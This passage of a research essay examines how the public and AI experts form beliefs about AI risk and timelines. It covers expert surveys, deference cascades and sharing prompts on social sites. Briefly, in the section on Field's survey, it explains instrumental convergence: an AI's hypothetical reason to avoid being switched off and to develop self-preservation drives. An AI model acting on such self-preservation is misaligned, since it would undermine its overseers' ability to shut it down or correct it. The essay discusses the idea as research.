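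There is currently no good way to tell whether the forecasts and delays described in the last section affected the public's timelines. Pew or Gallup could find out cheaply by asking the same people every year when they expect AI to do most jobs as well as humans, with "never" as one of the answers.

### Are people who see more about AI more worried?

Surveys often compare people who use AI with people who don't, and the results are mixed. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly were much more positive than average about its effects on society, with 51% expecting a positive impact and 27% a negative one.

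Both results can be true. A person who uses AI every day may be impressed by it, and so expect great benefits but also find extinction easier to imagine. The groups had also changed. By 2025 about a third of Americans used AI every week, so regular users were probably more like the general public than the enthusiasts of early 2023 were.

Using AI isn't the same as reading about it on Reddit, and none of these figures separates Reddit users from anyone else. Even if a survey did find that Reddit users worry more, the site might not be responsible. Take an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 of them programmers. Half of the programmers worry about AI, as do 20% of everyone else, and Reddit has no effect on anybody. Now suppose that 150 of the programmers use Reddit, but only 200 of the other 800 people do:

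| | People | Worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Reddit | 350 | 115 | 33% |
| Don't use Reddit | 650 | 145 | 22% |

Reddit users come out 11 points more worried, entirely because more of them are programmers.

A researcher who knew everyone's job could correct for this by comparing programmers with programmers. But nobody knows most of what makes people worry about AI. In an American study by the research group Clearer Thinking, a statistical model based mostly on demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were. The other 92% presumably includes personality, work, friends and past reading, any of which could also affect how much time someone spends on Reddit. Adjusting a survey for age, sex and politics would leave nearly all of that variation unexplained.

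Following the same people over time would show whether they started to worry before or after they joined an AI subreddit. But something else, such as losing a job to AI, could cause both the worry and the joining. The most convincing study would pay a random half of a group of regular readers to stay off AI threads for a month, then ask everyone to estimate the probability of extinction and the date of AGI.

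## Do experts form their views on AI risk any differently?

AI experts know far more than the public about how AI works, but many know little about the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. Their forecasts depend heavily on how a survey words its questions. Even people who think about AI risk for a living often take their timelines from a few colleagues. Unlike most of the research on headlines and votes, this evidence is about AI, but none of it records what experts read on Hacker News or Reddit, so it can't show that online discussion shapes their views.

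### Unfamiliar terms and sceptical answers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's work in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The respondents rated nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

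The clusters are looser than this suggests. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated but still worth worrying about.

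Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. An AI designed to cure cancer and one designed to win at chess both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither can succeed once it is off. This is one of the most basic arguments for AI risk, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

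The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Experts who knew less about these terms tended to be less concerned, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field concludes that there is a strong link between familiarity and concern, which seems overstated.

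### Does unfamiliarity cause the scepticism?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the research on AI risk, rather than because they disagree with it. This is plausible, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

The sample could also explain some of the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that also supported the survey. They would know the vocabulary, and most were presumably worried about AI before they applied. There were very few of them (the averages Field reports fit a group of seven), but a few people can shift the results of a survey this small.

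"Scalable oversight" means keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, only 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But that 15% is just four of about 26 people. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 out of 5 on the turn-off question, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out gives four of about 19, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the gap could be chance.

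About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, which could distort the results too. Sceptics who know the arguments well may be tired of them and delete such emails, while those who have never thought about the subject may answer out of curiosity. The survey would then overstate the share of sceptics who don't know the arguments.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the concept predicts. Experts often don't know the jargon of a neighbouring speciality, and 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised topic within machine learning itself.

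The best test of Field's explanation is a small experiment within the survey. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on the problem of aligning AI with human values
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
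- a Wired article about the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction, for comparison

They then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to change. It is at least some evidence against the theory that experts are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the risk, since reading about it should then have made a difference.

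The experiment was too small to support either conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, five headlines had an effect of 0.28 points on the public, and an effect that size would probably have gone undetected here. Reading a passage for under five minutes also can't make anyone familiar with a field.

Some of the experts' written objections resembled comments in a Hacker News thread. One expert saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph.

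There is very little evidence of what experts choose to read. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI researchers, which found that they preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers to more philosophical material. This could help explain why so few experts knew about instrumental convergence, but the interviews didn't track what the researchers actually read. Nobody seems to have logged experts' reading the way Glenski and colleagues logged clicks on Reddit.

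### Too much to read

Even experts can't follow everything in AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 people who worked with AI, including managers, data scientists and researchers. They did 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Many participants struggled to keep up with the field, and more did after ChatGPT came out. A manager said in 2023 that "your skill set becomes antiquated overnight". When asked about the future, an AI policy specialist joked about having trouble thinking beyond the weekend.

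Participants coped partly by using what sociologists call frames, ready-made ways of interpreting something new. "AI is a tool" is a frame, and so is "AI is a kind of mind". One participant, Edward, used the first when he said that AI is just a collection of methods with no moral component. Someone who sees AI as a tool is unlikely to wonder whether it might resist being turned off, because tools don't resist anything.

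People also chose frames to suit their audience. One participant told relatives, "I just sell data," which left out nearly everything about the job but gave them what they wanted to know. A headline similarly leaves out most of a paper but gives readers what they want to know.

Anthis and colleagues found a debate over whether AI is a passive tool or something like a humanlike mind, which resembles Field's two clusters. The resemblance makes the clusters more believable because the two studies used very different methods. But the participants came from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events, and the interviews weren't designed to measure how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The interviews are good evidence that professionals use shortcuts, but not good evidence of how much the shortcuts affect their beliefs about AI risk.

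### What experts disagree about

If experts disagreed mainly about facts, more reading should bring them closer to agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether facts are the main source of disagreement, using the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often cover AI. They used several AI models to break down guests' arguments from 2018 to March 2026, and found 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. They then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones to look for the claims at the root of each disagreement.

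| What the root disagreement was about | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| What is true now | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 11% |

(The remaining 4% or so were presumably about definitions.)

Current facts made up about 39% of the claims in these arguments, so people disagreed about facts much less than they talked about them. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today, and both think human extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. According to Field, LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero and Yampolskiy at 99%. Both have argued about this in public for years, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain the difference.

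But podcast guests aren't typical experts, and most have had more practice defending their views than the people who answered Field's survey. People's stated reasons may also differ from what convinced them. The AI models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions across all topics, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

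Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in discussion. Those experts, too, differed mostly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect, and they hardly moved closer to agreement. If months of discussion don't settle the matter, reading the article instead of just the headline won't either, though at most it may help people see what they disagree about.

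### 2047 or 2116?

Experts' timelines can also shift by decades with the wording of a question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116.

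A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so these dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The researchers who forecast occupations had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how hard some jobs are. Also, only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

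A subtler change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed time, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% or 90%. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first version and 17 years away with the second. The headline date of 2047 combines answers to both versions.

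Two accurate headlines about this survey could therefore give dates 69 years apart if one used the question about tasks and the other used the one about occupations. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* pools the answers to both questions and finds that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Questions about risk had the same problem. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate on one version was 5%. Kestin and Soares point out that this is a tenth of what the Harvard audience gave before the talk.

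The best explanation is probably that many AI researchers don't have a worked-out date or probability in mind and come up with one when asked. That would make them rather like the public. Their expertise is in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting.

They also seem to respond to big news. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for all tasks moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. By 2023 it had jumped to 2047. ChatGPT came out in between, and Pew found that the public became much more wary over roughly the same period. The jump may well have been sensible, because ChatGPT was real evidence about AI. But forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. (Those dates were much closer to begin with, so they had less room to move.)

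Such surveys also become news. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first one was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. Some researchers who took the later surveys had probably seen headlines about what researchers think.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. In spring 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

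Those dates are forecasts of when most of the panel's own members would *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 and then ten years of argument about it should answer 2045. The dates also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is a 40% chance overall. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

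Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. In an online forecasting survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date was 2030:

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |
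| Forecasters in an online survey | 2025 | AI better at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | 2050 (if before 2100) |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | 2047 (if before 2100) |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions, but it also depends on who answers. People who volunteer for a forecasting survey probably include many who already think AGI is close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a similar bias in surveys of researchers, who may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

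LEAP's experts have underestimated some near-term progress. In spring 2026, they expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also predicted a best score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed, though the problems change over time.

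This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it isn't proof. A forecaster who was wrong about a benchmark could still be right about AGI if good scores don't mean that AI can do most jobs.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure how much they change their minds. Panel members have twice forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. Experts updated slightly more than the public, but the figures don't show whether the experts were responding to evidence about AI or to what their colleagues were saying.

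Experts' estimates of AI risk depend mostly on how fast they assume AI will improve. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked them for the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Even a forecasting organisation can misreport what its own survey asked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2025 report said that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question was what percentage of panel members would *choose* "rapid" as the best description in 2030, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%.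 The institute later corrected the report.

The same critique mentions an earlier survey by the institute in which changing the wording altered people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5% and one in 15 million.

### Hearing the same report five times

Experts can't check everything, so they learn from each other. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that this can go wrong even when everyone is being sensible. In their model, people make the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Once the earlier choices outweigh any one person's evidence, everyone who follows copies them, which is called an information cascade.

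Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they expect AGI before 2040, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three. If the first two both say yes, a third researcher whose evidence points to no is outnumbered two to one, and reasonably says yes. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so a hundred people may say yes based on the evidence of only two.

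If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two researchers are in the same position, assuming people go with their own evidence when there is a tie. Any pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, so one cascade in five ends on the wrong answer, however many people join it. If 101 people had each reported their own evidence instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

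Cascades resemble the herding seen in votes, except that everyone in the model reasons carefully. They also happen with real people in laboratory experiments, according to a 1998 paper by Anderson and Holt, quoted in a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022). Timelines don't fit the model perfectly, because a date reveals more about a person's evidence than a yes or no does. But people who rely on others' dates can still make a related mistake by counting the same evidence more than once.

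Suppose a person gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. They then hear about a report that is three times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds by 3. The new odds are 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

Now suppose that the person hears the claim from five people who all got it from that report. The right answer is still 25%. But if the person treats them as five independent sources, the odds are multiplied by 3 each time:

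odds = (1/9) × 3^5 = 27, or about 96%

The person in the example went wrong because they didn't know that the five sources were really one, even though nobody lied and the arithmetic was sound. Sceptical claims can mislead people in the same way. One report with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 should lower the 10% to about 4%, but someone who counts five echoes of that report as independent evidence would lower it to about 0.05%.

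Something like this happened to Evan Gaensbauer, who commented on Clarke's post. In 2018, more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. Gaensbauer talked to a couple of those people, who had got it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI lab DeepMind. So the dozen or more predictions may have rested mostly on one person's opinion. But Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

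### Who do AI safety researchers listen to?

Clarke suspected that nearly all knowledge about AI timelines came from about ten people, while everyone else treated each other's views as independent evidence. So Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a related site, whose timelines they deferred to most. The 91 respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

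That is a short list, and the people on it don't hold fully independent views. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. The number of people who named themselves is more encouraging, but some may have overestimated their independence. One respondent later suspected that a view that had felt independent came largely from spending time with a group of people and picking up their beliefs. The survey was small and open to anyone, so it shows that deference was common on these forums but not how common it is among AI safety researchers in general.

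Deference to a few people can have practical consequences, because an error in a single estimate matters much more when a large funder relies on it. Yudkowsky argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, allocated its money based on bad timelines. He writes that as late as 2020, its position seemed to centre on Cotra's estimate that AGI was about 30 years away. A reply to the post disputes that Cotra's estimate has aged worse than Yudkowsky's own views.

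### When deferring makes sense

People should sometimes defer to others. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that this is reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about AI or haven't spent much time on the arguments. Nobody works out an AI timeline entirely alone, since that would mean ignoring every existing forecast and learning machine learning from scratch, as *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* points out. The people who trusted Hassabis in 2018 got a better forecast than they could probably have made themselves.

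But it is hard to know who to trust. A good record on short-term questions doesn't help much, because people with similar records can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

Experts' existing beliefs can also influence which field they choose. According to another comment on Clarke's post, about 70% of philosophers of religion lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all the philosophers surveyed. This is probably because believers are more likely to take up the subject, not because philosophers of religion have seen better evidence. Similarly, people who already fear AI may be more likely to become safety researchers, and people who don't may be more likely to build it. Surveys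 of either group about AI risk therefore partly reflect what its members believed before they joined.

People can also overreact to someone they distrust. In the same discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls this "anti-deference". If AI safety researchers don't take Gary Marcus seriously and he says that AGI is far away, they might become even more confident that it is close. Even if his argument is weak, that isn't evidence that AGI is close.

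Clarke advises people who don't have time to form their own view to say whose view they are using, instead of just saying "median 2040". Listeners could then recognise when five people are repeating the same report and count them as one source.

Some people distinguish the view they reached themselves from the view they hold after listening to others. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* usually gives probabilities close to their independent view, "to avoid deference cascades". In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog gives both. Reasoning on his own, he thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He is more agnostic after taking other people's views into account. Quoting only his independent view would make him sound much surer of doom than he is.

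## Do prompts and small obstacles get people to read first?

A small obstacle can get more people to open an article before they share it, though probably most still won't. The main evidence for this is two percentages that Twitter published in 2020 without the underlying numbers. The evidence on reminders to think about accuracy is much better, but those reminders aim to stop people from sharing falsehoods, not to get them to read. None of the tests below used stories about AI.

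Friction is a small deliberate obstacle, such as a prompt or a delay, placed before an action. A prompt shifts people's attention, a delay makes the action take longer, and a quiz tests whether they understood the article. Designs often combine these effects, since even a reminder takes a moment to dismiss.

### Twitter's prompt to open the article

Twitter began testing its prompt on Android phones in mid-2020. Anyone who tried to retweet an article they hadn't clicked on saw a message that began "Headlines don't tell the full story". They could open the article or retweet it anyway. That September, Twitter announced in posts quoted by Search Engine Journal that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. The number of people who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%, and some opened it and then decided not to retweet.

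Suppose 100 people want to share a link and 25 of them would open it first, roughly in line with the Facebook figures Dolan describes. If a prompt raises the number who open it by 40%, 35 people open the link and 65 still don't. If only 5 would have opened it without the prompt, the same 40% increase adds 2 people.

Twitter didn't publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Inquirer Technology's *How are Twitter users responding to the platform's 'read the news story'* (2020) reported that 40% of the users in the test clicked the links, which is a different and possibly much more impressive result.

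The announcement also left out how many people took part and how long they spent on the articles. Twitter didn't specify whether people shared less fake news either, as The Next Web's *Twitter will soon call you out for retweeting articles* points out. Some of the extra clicks may have come from people who had already read the article. According to *Are you sure you want to share that*, Twitter checked only for recent clicks on its own site, so someone who had read the article in print would still see the prompt. If they opened the link only because of the prompt, Twitter would count a success although they had learned nothing.

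The prompt may also lose its effect as people get used to it. Twitter planned to shrink it after people had seen it once, which makes it less annoying but also easier to ignore. The published figures don't show whether it still worked after repeated viewings.

### Complying with one word

Twitter tried another kind of friction around the 2020 American election. When people went to retweet something, the site prompted them to add a comment, which would make it a "quote tweet". Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%.

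Those percentages imply that quote tweets made up roughly 6% of shares before the change. So for every 1,000 earlier shares, there were about 216 fewer retweets afterwards and about 16 more quote tweets. Twitter found that 45% of the additional quote tweets were a single word, or about 7 of the 16. It dropped the prompt that December.

The extra step apparently did far more to stop people from sharing than to make them think. That could still be worthwhile on a site full of nonsense, but good articles presumably lose some readers too. The prompt may not explain the whole drop in sharing, because Twitter made several other changes at the time and compared sharing before and after without a control group.

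A pause may help more if people have to do a task during it. *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* reports an online experiment in which people who had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false headlines, but just as willing to share accurate ones. However, the participants knew they were in a study. On a real site, many people would probably type one word, as they did on Twitter.

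A simple delay still has supporters. University of Copenhagen (2025) describes a computer model by Laura Jahn and Vincent Hendricks of how a small pause before sharing would affect what spreads on sites such as X and Bluesky. The main uncertainty is how real people would react to the pause, which a simulation can't establish.

### A quiz before commenting

In February 2017, NRKbeta, the technology site of Norway's public broadcaster, began requiring readers of some stories to answer three multiple-choice questions before they could comment. This requirement was much harder to meet without reading the story. The site's editor also hoped that spending 15 seconds on the quiz would make people less angry.

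CJR's *A news site gave would-be commenters a quiz. Here's what happened* (2018) reports that after ten months, readers had passed the quiz about 5,500 times, failed it 11,000 times and left about 1,200 comments across 30 stories.

The ratio of two failures to every pass doesn't show how many readers never passed, because it counts attempts, not people. It would be the same if everyone had failed twice and then passed. About 1,600 of the failures came from one story where the site's staff had forgotten to mark the correct answer. Others probably came from foreigners who had heard about the quiz and couldn't read Norwegian.

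Readers passed the quiz more than four times for every comment posted. Ståle Grut, the journalist who came up with the quiz, thinks many readers treated it as a game and never meant to comment. Others may have planned to comment, read the article properly and found that they had nothing to add, which would be a success for the quiz. We can't tell from the counts how many readers were in each group.

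There is only anecdotal evidence that the comments got better. Under one story mocking the excitement over the iPhone X, readers argued fiercely about whether to capitalize the "i" in iPhone. NRKbeta switched on the quiz after a few hours, and the argument stopped abruptly. But such arguments tend to end on their own, and the site never randomly chose which stories got a quiz.

A quiz can also drive away people whose comments would be useful. In Nieman Lab's *Remember that Norwegian site that made readers take a quiz before commenting* (2017), Grut says that the quiz favoured "the most eager with the most time on their hands", and that quality and tone sometimes declined as a result. Having to answer three questions may put off someone with one useful correction, but probably not someone who argues about AI several times a week.

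Coral, which makes its own commenting software, objects that journalists have to write the questions, a heavy burden for a newspaper that publishes 1,200 stories a day. Grut also admitted to Nieman Lab that people with technical experience could get around the quiz fairly easily. A large share of Hacker News users have that experience. A language model could now write the questions for every link, but commenters could just as easily use one to answer them.

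### Reminders about accuracy

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, started from the observation that people share headlines they wouldn't call true. They showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. People asked to judge accuracy rated the true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than the false ones. Others were asked whether they would consider sharing each headline, and they said yes to the true ones only 6 points more often. For example, 16% of Republicans believed a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

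The researchers' explanation is that people care about accuracy but don't think about it while they scroll. To test this, they asked some participants to first rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. In two experiments with about 1,500 people in total, this at least doubled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines.

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines from 0.34 to 0.31, a fall of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed, from 0.396 to 0.404. The paper also reports a 72% improvement in "sharing discernment", the gap between the two, but that figure is large mostly because the initial gap was tiny.

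All 20 experiments came from the researchers' own group, but they guarded against cherry-picking by including unpublished experiments and analysing them all in the same way. They also note that other teams have replicated the effect. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, which used headlines about COVID-19, found a similar drop of 9.4%. So the effect on what people say they would share seems real but modest. The effect was undetectable in the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks, and they may be the best stand-ins for people half-reading a feed.

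### Reminders on real feeds

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a reminder on 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. On a randomly chosen date, they sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. They then compared what recipients shared over the next 24 hours with what users still waiting for a message shared.

Fact-checkers rated the quality of these users' sources at an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The message raised that by 0.007, or about 2%. On days when people would have tweeted at all, the increase was 4.8%, which still left their sources below Fox News (0.39).

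*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports a later and far larger experiment, in which a team at Meta replaced some of the ads shown to 33 million Facebook users with reminders about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder reduced the number who shared any in the following hour by 2.6%, from about 219 in every 10,000 to 213. Over the full three weeks, in which people got about three reminders each, the reminders had no detectable effect.

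In a companion experiment on Twitter, academic researchers showed people about three reminders a day for more than a week, and the share of active users spreading low-quality links fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. They rotated 50 different videos so that people wouldn't tune them out. This suggests that reminders need repeating and that someone has to keep making new ones, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to show that variety made the difference. Lin says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap* that different prompts, reaching more people for longer, could have a much larger effect, which is possible, but none of the results here are close to that large.

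### Asking Reddit to check the story

Only one of these tests took place on a link aggregator. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, worked with the moderators of r/worldnews, who listed news sites that they considered often unreliable, such as the Daily Mail and the New York Post. Over ten weeks from December 2016, software randomly assigned 1,104 discussions of articles from these sites to get one of three treatments:

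- a message pinned above the comments, asking readers to look for further evidence and post links to it
- the same message with a suggestion to consider downvoting unreliable articles
- no message

Both messages made individual comments more likely to include a link. Matias estimates that the fact-checking message could produce 27 more comments a day with links, on a forum that got 494 comments a day on such articles. He didn't assess the quality of the links.

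Nieman Lab's *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges* (2017) reported that the messages doubled the number of comments with links. But discussions with the fact-checking message averaged only 12 comments, compared with 61 when there was no message and 22 when the message also mentioned downvoting. If the share of comments with links doubled from about 5.5% to 11%, a typical discussion would have gone from about three comments with links to one or two. These figures are rough because a few enormous threads can distort an average, but the discussions may have become better sourced mostly because they had far fewer comments.

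Matias worried that asking people to fact-check would backfire, because more comments might lead Reddit to promote the article. The test he planned in advance found no clear effect on rank. In a later analysis, articles with the fact-checking message ranked up to 25 places lower, enough to hide them from most readers. Both messages also lowered the articles' vote scores. Strangely, the message that mentioned downvoting had no clear effect on rank, so the 25-place drop is tentative.

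Still, pinning a message takes almost no effort, and the message fills the top spot, which might otherwise go to a joke or a dismissal from someone who hasn't opened the link.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested more specific prompts on people who had already chosen to share disinformation. After a nudge meant to distract them from their feelings, 66% still shared it, compared with 70% after a nudge to take another perspective and 78% after existing kinds of nudge. Since everyone in this group had chosen to share at first, the rate could only fall, and some people might have changed their minds if they had been asked again without a nudge.

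*Good news or bad news* gave high-school students a prompt warning that positive content is more likely to be misinformation. They became less willing to share false information, but also slightly less willing to share true information. A prompt saying that "frightening AI headlines are often exaggerated" could easily make people less willing to share well-founded warnings about AI, too.

Other new tests measured outcomes less closely related to reading. Lazard, Lake and colleagues, in *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media* (2026), found that prompts made people more likely to intervene against false posts, for example by flagging them. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity* (2026), encouraging curiosity on an experimental social network raised the share of posts with a question mark from 52% to 75%. More questions would improve many threads about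 AI, but a question mark doesn't show that the poster was curious or had read the article.

### Would this help with AI headlines?

Accuracy prompts probably wouldn't help much with the AI titles that mislead people most, because the prompts work only when something already looks wrong to the reader. Across 15 of their experiments, Pennycook and Rand found a correlation of 0.77 between how accurate a headline seemed and how the prompt changed sharing. The prompt reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines. "AI 2027" and "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" are titles of real documents, so someone who stops to ask whether they are accurate will reasonably say yes and share them.

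A prompt to open the article suits these cases better, because the article contains the missing date range or success rate. A quiz would suit them better still. Asking whether the four-hour figure refers to the AI's time or a person's would have stopped several commenters who misread METR's graph, though perhaps also some who understood it but didn't want to answer a question before commenting.

Whether any of this changes beliefs is even less clear. Twitter counted clicks, NRKbeta counted quiz attempts, and Matias counted links and votes. People share things they don't believe, so they may share less without changing their minds. Less sharing could still affect other people's beliefs, since reading a false headline makes it seem more true later.

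*Combating misinformation*, which did measure belief, tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans. It found that a wide variety of them could make people better at telling true headlines from false or misleading ones, and more selective about what they would share. But the headlines were about health and politics, and fact-checkers could mark them right or wrong, which nobody can do yet for a prediction like "AGI by 2035".

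## Which voting, ranking and moderation rules improve discussion?

Pinning a community's rules above the comments is one of the easiest and best-supported ways to improve a discussion. Experiments also support moving hostile posts down a feed and having an AI suggest politer wording, though the tests were short. Support for Hacker News's rules on titles and AI-written comments, and for LessWrong's separate votes for quality and agreement, comes mainly from the experience of the people who run those sites. Nearly all of the evidence is about politics, science or programming, so applying it to threads about AI takes some guesswork.

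### What counts as better

In *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe four dimensions of good discussion. People should give arguments (rationality), listen and respond to each other (interactivity), have the same chance to take part (equality) and treat each other with respect (civility).

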